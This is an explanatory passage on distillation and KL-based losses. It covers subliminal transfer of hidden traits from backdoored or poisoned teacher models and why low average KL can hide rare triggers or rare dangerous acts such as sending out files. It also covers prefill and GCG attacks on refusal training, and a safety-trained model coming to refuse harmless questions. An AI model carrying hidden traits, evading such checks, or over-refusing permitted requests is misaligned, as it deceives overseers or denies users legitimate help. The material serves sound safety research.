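In the weather example, the frozen copy gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the student gives (0, 0, 1) after reading "tq". With forward KL, the gradient on the student's logits is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), which moves the student directly toward the normal answer. Output matching can therefore remove a backdoor precisely when the developer knows the trigger, but finding the trigger is hard.

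### Subliminal learning

Clean data protects less against hidden traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes picked up the same preference, although the data never mentioned animals. The researchers called this *subliminal learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

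They also proved a theorem about why it happens when teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. Let L be a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger. The teacher takes one small gradient step on L, which moves it to

θ_T = θ₀ + εd, with d = −∇L(θ₀)

The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small step, with learning rate η, toward the teacher's outputs on some other set of inputs. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output on those inputs for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs there have changed by about εJd. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its step is approximately

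Δθ_S = ηε JᵀJ d

and its loss on the trait changes by approximately

−d · Δθ_S = −ηε ‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student either moves toward the trait or doesn't move along the teacher's direction at all. It moves toward the trait whenever Jd isn't zero, meaning that the teacher's update changes the teacher's outputs on the student's training inputs, whatever those inputs are about. The sign is the same with a KL loss.

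A model with two weights, both starting at zero, illustrates this. Let the trait's strength be w₁ and the output on unrelated text be w₁ + w₂. The teacher raises w₁ to 0.1, so its output on the unrelated text rises to 0.1. When the student is trained to match that output with a learning rate of 0.5, each of its weights rises by 0.05. It now matches the teacher's output and has the trait at half the teacher's strength. If the unrelated output had depended only on w₂, the student's weights would not have changed. In a network that started from other weights, the trait might depend on w₁ − w₂ instead, and the same step would leave it unchanged. This is another reason to start a student from fresh weights, as Unlearn-and-Distill does.

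The theorem applies when the teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher has moved only slightly from them, and the student takes a single small step on the teacher's actual outputs. Real training takes many steps. The theorem also doesn't predict how strong the trait will become.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student then learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise, and reached 55.3% accuracy on digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradients for matching and for reading digits were slightly aligned on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each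 update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

They also tried a KL penalty that kept the student's extra outputs close to their starting values and faded to zero by the end of training. The penalty delayed the transfer, but the student still ended with 49.0% accuracy. Other researchers had reported success with this method on small language models, so its effect may depend on the setting. Removing the shared component works better, but it requires examples of the trait, which a developer doesn't have if the trait is unknown.

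How much hidden behaviour transfers also depends on the student's training inputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) includes tests of ordinary networks that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. A poisoned teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student was trained to match only its outputs for digits. Two convolutional networks picked up almost none of the confusion. A narrow, simpler network made the error about 41% as often as its teacher, and wider versions made it less often. In another test, transfer weakened when the teacher had moved far from the shared starting weights, where the theorem's approximation no longer holds.

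Language models show the same sensitivity to the training method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that training all the weights did not pass on a preference in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Transfer was reliable with LoRA and Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low training loss without passing on the trait. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so it gives the direction of the effect but little indication of when the effect will be large enough to notice.

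The theorem also suggests that reminder training could in principle bring back a hidden trait, because the backdoored model's answers come from weights very close to those of the model being trained on them. Using only a few hundred examples limits that risk but doesn't remove it.

### Distilling capabilities without the trait

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, looked for ways to transfer an ability from a teacher model to a student without also transferring a trait. They instructed the teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to prefer owls, wolves or elephants, as a harmless stand-in for misaligned goals. They trained the student, Llama 3.3 70B, on the teacher's answers to chat requests and olympiad mathematics problems, after filtering out any mention of the animal. Every run used 16,000 training examples, counting repeats.

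| Training data | States the teacher's preference, % | Olympiad mathematics, % |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 different examples, one pass | 34 | 77 |
| 1,000 examples, 16 passes | 2 | About the same |
| 16,000 examples, questions reworded | 22 | 78 |
| 16,000 examples, answers reworded in sections | 11 | 73 |
| 16,000 examples, answers reworded as a whole | 5 | 53 |

Training the student repeatedly on a small set of examples nearly eliminated the preference without reducing mathematics performance. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the student memorises particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern behind them, but they aren't sure of the mechanism. In the runs with 8 or 16 passes, the preference rose before it fell, so stopping early could leave more of it in place.

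Rewording the answers removed much of the preference but also some of the gain in mathematics. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the preference is lost because its signal depends on exact statistical patterns in the text, which small changes destroy. Here the student reworded the answers itself, and when it rewrote whole answers, it often shortened them and lost useful reasoning. Replacing up to 20% of the teacher's data with the student's own answers also reduced both the preference and the gain in mathematics. Mixing in a model's own answers preserves what it could already do, which is less helpful when the aim is to learn something new.

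The other effective method was inoculation prompting. Naming the preferred animal in the training prompt suppressed the transfer with little effect on mathematics performance. A prompt that expressed a love of animals in general worked less well. Inoculation prompting therefore suits cases where the trait is known, which is not a requirement for repeating fewer examples.

The teacher and student came from different model families, so shared starting weights aren't necessary for every kind of transfer. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that an animal preference is simple enough to cross between families, and that the student may partly have learned to favour a word rather than the animal it names. These defences might work differently on a more complex trait. In separate experiments on concealment, they found that distilled students can disclose a hidden behaviour more readily than their teachers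 do.

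## What each loss can and cannot guarantee

A model with a backdoor can have the same training loss as a clean one. Any loss is an average over particular texts, so what a low loss guarantees depends on the texts used and on what the loss compares on them.

### What a low task-specific loss proves

Suppose a model's cross-entropy on questions from some task averages L nats per answer, summed over the answer's tokens. The average probability that it gives to the reference answer is then at least

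e^(−L)

because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. With L = 0.1, the model reproduces the reference answer at least 90% of the time.

A developer can measure a model's general capabilities only on a sample of questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a score between 0 and 1 averaged over n independent questions lies within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of its true average with 95% confidence. For 1,000 questions, that is 4.3 percentage points. This bound holds only if the questions weren't used to train the model or choose the checkpoint.

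The loss on the new task doesn't measure performance on any other task. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁ + w₂ on the new task and w₁ − w₂ on an old one, where 1 is the right output for both. The weights (1, 0) get both tasks right. The weights (0, 1) also have zero loss on the new task but output −1 on the old one. Both tasks use both weights, so sharing weights doesn't protect the old task. Language models differ in the same way. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) compared RL and SFT models that were equally accurate on the new task but kept different amounts of their old abilities.

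A task-specific loss also leaves some behaviour within its own task unconstrained, at points the example answers never reach. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) studies how likely a model is to turn back and refuse after it has begun to comply with a harmful request. SFT on a written refusal scores the model only on the tokens of that refusal. The paper proves that two models can have equal loss even if one always turns back from a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof lets the probabilities after different openings vary independently, which a network with shared weights doesn't allow. It therefore shows that the loss alone doesn't guarantee that a model will turn back, but a real network may still generalise well.

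Their example of one that didn't is a Qwen2.5-14B model that other researchers had trained on refusals of disguised harmful requests. It almost always refused when given a request alone. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, it no longer refused directly, and mostly stopped abruptly or repeated meaningless tokens. The model had learned one specific refusal sentence. Training had raised the log-probability of that sentence by 4.0 nats per token, while lowering that of generic refusals by 45.5.

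### From KL divergence to a change in score

If the KL divergence from the original model is zero after every possible partial answer to an input, the modified model gives every full answer the same probability as the original. The two then behave identically on that input under the same sampling settings. Training rarely brings the KL to exactly zero, so a developer needs to know how much the models' behavior can differ when it is small.

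Pinsker's inequality answers this. Let P and Q be the two models' probabilities over whole answers, and let a test give each answer a score between 0 and 1. The models' average scores then differ by at most

√( KL / 2 )

*ThinkSafe* (2026) derives it by sorting the answers into two groups. The score that separates the models most gives 1 to every answer that P makes more likely than Q does, and 0 to the rest. If P gives the first group a total probability of a and Q gives it b, the average scores differ by a − b. Sorting the answers into groups discards information and so can only lower the KL, which means that

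KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[ (1 − a)/(1 − b) ]

The right-hand side and its first derivative with respect to a are both zero at a = b, and its second derivative, 1/[a(1 − a)], is at least 4. The right-hand side is therefore at least 2(a − b)², and rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

In the weather example, the damaged model was 0.085 nats from the original, so no score could differ by more than 0.206. The probability of "sunny" actually dropped by 0.2.

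Longer answers weaken the guarantee, because the KL between whole answers is the sum of the expected KL at each token. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* states the resulting limit for a score with range B and answers of up to H tokens:

change in average score ≤ B √( (H/2) × mean KL per token )

The table applies it to scores between 0 and 1.

| Mean KL per token, nats | Tokens | Total KL, nats | Largest possible change, points |
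|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | 15.8 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.004 | 500 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.0000004 | 500 | 0.0002 | 1 |

At 0.001 nats per token, the bound allows a model that scored 90% with 500-token answers to drop to 40%, so it is nearly useless as a guarantee. Quantization-aware distillation left Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter model about 0.004 nats per token from its original. If that figure held for the model's own 500-token answers, the bound would allow any score, although the reported benchmark scores dropped by only 0.4 and 2 points.

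A total change of 0.5 nats can lower a score from 90% to about 42% if all of it falls on the few tokens that decide the answer, so most of the bound's looseness doesn't come from the inequality itself. In practice, much of the change probably falls on wording that doesn't affect the score, and a mean over tokens can't distinguish the two cases.

The bound also assumes random sampling from the model's probabilities, but many applications always take the most likely token. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, and the modified model swaps them, the KL is only 0.000008 nats, but the chosen word changes every time. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) makes the same point about mean token KL, so it reports top-token agreement and benchmark accuracy as separate results.

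### Whose answers the average covers

Token-level KL sums to the KL between whole answers only if it is forward KL on text sampled from the original model or reverse KL on text sampled from the modified model. In either case, Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a bound on how far the two models' answer probabilities can differ on the inputs covered. Token-level KL on text written by people or a third model gives neither the whole-answer KL nor this bound, because both models may rarely write anything like that text.

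Suppose the modified model starts one answer in a hundred with "Sure" and then gives dangerous advice, while the original starts that way once in a million. Forward KL, measured on the original's answers, gives almost no weight to what follows "Sure", whereas reverse KL is measured on the modified model's answers, one in a hundred of which contains it.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues build a safety method on this difference. Their student receives a disguised harmful request and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the plain request and supplies target probabilities for each token of the student's answer, which the student learns to match with reverse KL. They prove that, after any opening, the two models' chances of turning back from a harmful answer differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the reverse KL between their continuations. If the teacher turns back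 95% of the time and K is 0.02 nats, the student does so at least 85% of the time. If the teacher turns back only 10% of the time, a student that matches it perfectly also turns back only 10% of the time.

Their training loss guarantees less than their theorem, as they explain. It averages over tokens, whereas the theorem sums over them, and it trains only on answers that a judge model has marked harmful. It also merges all but the teacher's most likely tokens into a single group. Merging outcomes can lower the measured KL but never raise it, by the data processing inequality (*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, 2026).

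The source of the training text can matter less for measured performance than for the proof. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* reports that students trained with forward KL did well whether the text came from the student, the teacher or a blend of the two. Results with reverse KL depended much more on the source and were best with the student's own text.

In self-distillation, the teacher's extra context adds to the distance from the original model. *CRISP* (2026), which teaches models to reason more concisely, gives the bound

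distance from the original ≤ √( KL from the teacher / 2 ) + distance caused by the instruction

Distance here means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers. An instruction to be brief may hardly change the answer to a hard problem, which makes the second term small. A demonstration of a new task usually changes the answer more. In the weather example, the demonstration moved the probability of "sunny" from 0.7 to 0.3, a distance of 0.4, so a student 0.02 nats from its teacher could be up to 0.5 from the original. The bound holds on the training prompts, provided the teacher stays fixed.

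### Rare triggers, rare acts and missing inputs

A small average can conceal a total failure on a few inputs. If a trigger appears in one input per million and changes the output there by 10 nats, it adds

10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats

to the average. On a triggered input where the original model was certain of its answer, a forward KL of 10 nats means that the modified model gives that answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Pinsker's inequality still holds, and correctly says that the average score has changed by at most 0.2 points. That is little comfort if an attacker chooses the inputs.

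Rare acts pose a similar problem even on ordinary inputs. Say a model used to send files out without permission in one answer per million and now does so in 1% of answers. If everything else stays in proportion, the KL between whole answers is

forward: 0.000001 log(0.000001/0.01) + 0.999999 log(0.999999/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

reverse: 0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

Averaged over 500 tokens, these come to 0.00002 and 0.00016 nats per token, both far below the 0.004 that remained after Nvidia's distillation. A ten-thousandfold increase in a dangerous act could therefore go unnoticed in either average.

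Reverse KL penalizes the new behavior eight times as heavily as forward KL does, so it is better at preventing the model from learning rare bad behaviors. Forward KL is still better at preventing the loss of rare abilities.

The bound gives little protection to kinds of input that are rare in the matching data. If one text in 10,000 is Faroese, an average of 0.001 nats is compatible with 10 nats on every Faroese text. Inputs outside the matching data get no protection. *ThinkSafe* likewise says its analysis doesn't establish preservation on a different distribution of prompts, and the theorem in *RL's Razor* has the same limit.

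Matching often carries over to other inputs through shared weights, but a developer has to measure how far. Akhondzadeh and colleagues added a reverse-KL penalty on ordinary chat requests to keep their model helpful. They tested it on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. After one round of training, a Llama model with the penalty answered 75.6% of them, while one without it answered none. But after five rounds, even with the penalty throughout, their Qwen model's rate had fallen from 84.0% to 31.2%, although its MMLU score had dropped by less than a point.

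*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* presents a method meant to limit output changes on old-task inputs without storing those inputs. In its experiments, the usual KL penalty on new-task inputs slowed learning and didn't reduce forgetting. The method instead starts from the KL on old-task inputs, whose value near the old weights depends on how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. It then discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This reduced forgetting in models of three sizes. But the derivation drops the higher-order terms and the interactions between weights, and uses past movement as a stand-in for sensitivity, so the original bound no longer guarantees the result.

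Even identical outputs on every input would not guarantee that two models respond the same way to further training. Lee and colleagues' oracle-matching experiment showed that an ability can return quickly with further training, even after a nearly perfect match.

### Old and new behaviour as two clusters

Bounds like Pinsker's assume nothing about how a model learns. Two theories from 2026 reach stronger conclusions by assuming more.

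In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, published in March, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan work out the mathematics of Chen and colleagues' two-peaked picture, with one cluster of outputs for old behaviour and one for new. The clusters are bell curves of the same shape, with centres δ standard deviations apart. The model puts a share β of its probability on the old cluster. It can forget either because β falls to zero or because the old cluster's centre drifts.

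When the clusters don't overlap, the forward-KL loss on new data alone is

log[ 1/(1 − β) ] + mismatch within the new cluster

The first term is 0.69 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.11 at β = 0.1. It reaches zero only at β = 0, so training on new data alone removes the old behaviour, even if the model starts with a perfect copy of it. This conclusion holds for any two distinct distributions, not just the bell curves.

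With reverse KL and a target that includes the old behaviour, the best β equals the old behaviour's share of the target. The pull on an old centre that is already correct depends on how often an old output could be mistaken for a new one. With equal shares, that probability is at most ½ exp(−δ²/8), which is 6.8% at a separation δ of 4 and 0.017% at 8. Sampling can still cause the old behaviour to be missed. If β has fallen to 1%, a batch of 64 outputs has a 53% chance of containing no old behaviour, and the update then acts as if only the new task existed. Filling 5% of each batch with stored old examples reduces this chance to 2%, and reweighting the examples keeps the objective the same.

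Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also analyse Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). In their model of it, the teacher moves partly toward the student and partly toward a fixed anchor, which represents the mixture of old and new behaviour implied by the demonstration. If the teacher moves toward the anchor at all, and if student and teacher start close enough to it and take small steps, both converge to the anchor. The student then keeps exactly as much old behaviour as the anchor contains.

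Real models differ from the theory in three ways. The theory has no prompts, so old and new behaviour compete for the same probability. A language model can tell from the prompt which behaviour is wanted, so one that never answers chemistry questions in French may still use French elsewhere. The theory also gives each cluster its own centre, whereas in a network an update for one kind of output can change the other. Finally, the reverse-KL result requires a target that already contains the old behaviour, but the penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning supplies only the original model's answers to new-task questions, which is a much narrower target.

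The assumption of a fixed anchor is also doubtful, because a demonstration's effect depends on the teacher's current weights, which change during training. Under the theorem, the gap between student and teacher shrinks by a constant factor at every step. *Denser ≠ Better* measured that gap for SDPO, a close relative of SDFT, and found that the gap grew late in mathematics training when the teacher moved 2% or 5% of the way toward the student at each step.

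### Reasoning as a walk on a graph

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) models reasoning as a walk on a graph without loops. Each node is a state of the argument, such as an equation. States that differ only by routine algebra form a cluster, and the hard steps lead from one cluster to another. A task consists of a starting point and a cluster that contains the right conclusion.

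They assume that the original model has mastered the routine steps but seldom takes a correct hard step. Under this assumption, the model nearly always reaches a node where a correct hard step is available, and it reaches each such node reasonably often. They also assume that related tasks never disagree about which hard step is correct at a node, so tasks can conflict only over routine steps.

In this version of self-distillation, the student generates its own path, and the teacher receives a hint that lists the hard steps on one correct path. The hint changes the teacher's probabilities only at the nodes it names. At every other node the teacher and student agree, so the KL gradient is zero and the weights for that node don't change. SFT instead trains the model on every step of the correct path, including the routine ones.

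Under these assumptions, later self-distillation never lowers the probability of a correct hard step that the model learned for an earlier task. With high probability, the guaranteed success rate on the earlier task also still holds. SFT drives the probability of old correct paths that conflict with the new task toward zero. If six of an old task's ten equally likely correct paths conflict, its success rate can fall from 95% to at most about 38%. However, SFT can correct the original model's mistakes in routine steps, while self-distillation preserves them.

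Uemura and Suzuki tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability problems. Self-distillation preserved the model's algebra performance, while SFT lost much of it. However, each hint changed the teacher at only one wrong turn, and a cap kept the hinted teacher within 0.1 nats of the unhinted one. These choices enforce much of the localisation that the theory relies on. An ordinary demonstration affects more of the teacher's output. For instance, giving Kaur and colleagues' teacher the solution made it less likely to write "wait" and "maybe".

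The graph model also has separate weights for the steps out of each node, so training at one node can't disturb another. Language models have no such separation, and the subliminal learning theorem shows how matching outputs on unrelated text can shift behaviour elsewhere. The graph model explains well why narrow corrections should cause little forgetting, but it doesn't establish that self-distillation makes narrow corrections in practice.

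One of its results is that if training never visits some cluster, a model can succeed almost every time from the task's usual starting point and still fail almost every time from a step inside that cluster. A benchmark that always starts at the beginning would miss this failure, but a user who pastes in a half-finished solution might encounter it.

### What held-out testing adds

Testing examines the finished model, whatever loss produced it, with the same scoring and sampling settings as in real use. It also gives a guarantee of its own. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is

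(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes all n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate p is roughly 3/n, which comes from setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Hoeffding's inequality is much weaker here, since it still allows a failure rate of 7% after 300 clean trials. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces the difference to Pinsker's inequality, which converts a tighter KL bound into Hoeffding's and makes it much looser when the observed failure rate is near zero. The KL from a rate of 0 to a rate of p is −log(1 − p), and limiting it to (log 20)/n gives the clean-trial formula again.

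The count assumes that testers draw inputs independently from the same source as real use, choose the model before testing and recognise every failure. A developer who tests ten checkpoints and keeps one that passes needs about 530 clean trials to rule out a 1% failure rate, because testing more checkpoints makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. A test of 100,000 random inputs would miss a one-in-a-million trigger 90% of the time, and so would an average KL computed on those inputs.

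Attackers don't draw their inputs at random. GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply, failed on all 100 harmful requests in the test of Akhondzadeh and colleagues' final Qwen model. This puts an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate for similar requests and the same search. The researchers note that another random start or a longer search might still succeed. Prompts written by a diffusion language model succeeded on 11 of the same 100 requests.

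If a developer can name an act in advance, the model's probabilities let them test for it with less sampling. For example, if an unauthorised transfer must begin with a particular command, the developer can read the command's probability at that point in the text. This reveals a 1% chance immediately, whereas sampling would take about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of producing the command at least once. The method covers only the contexts and commands that the developer thought to check.

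The table sets out what theory and experiment support for each loss.

| Loss | Proven | Measured | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific loss | Performance on the task's own distribution, within sampling error | Little forgetting with gentle settings on some tasks, severe forgetting in other runs | A high task score means that other abilities have survived |
| Forward KL from the original model | Scores on matched inputs change by at most √(KL/2), if the original model wrote the text; complete loss of a behaviour costs infinite KL | Recovery of much of the accuracy lost in quantisation; less forgetting when general answers accompany a new task | A small average rules out triggers, rare new acts or failures on unmatched inputs |
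| Reverse KL from the original model | The same limit, if the modified model wrote the text; rare new acts cost more than under forward KL | Partial repair of instruction-following after fine-tuning; partial transfer from ordinary chat to alarming but harmless questions | Rare abilities survive; a penalty on new-task inputs protects old tasks |
| Self-distillation with extra context | With a fixed teacher, distance from the original on training prompts is at most √(KL/2) plus the effect of the context; no forgetting in the graph model | Less forgetting than SFT in several studies; collapse over four tasks with a moving teacher | Training on the model's own text is enough to prevent forgetting |
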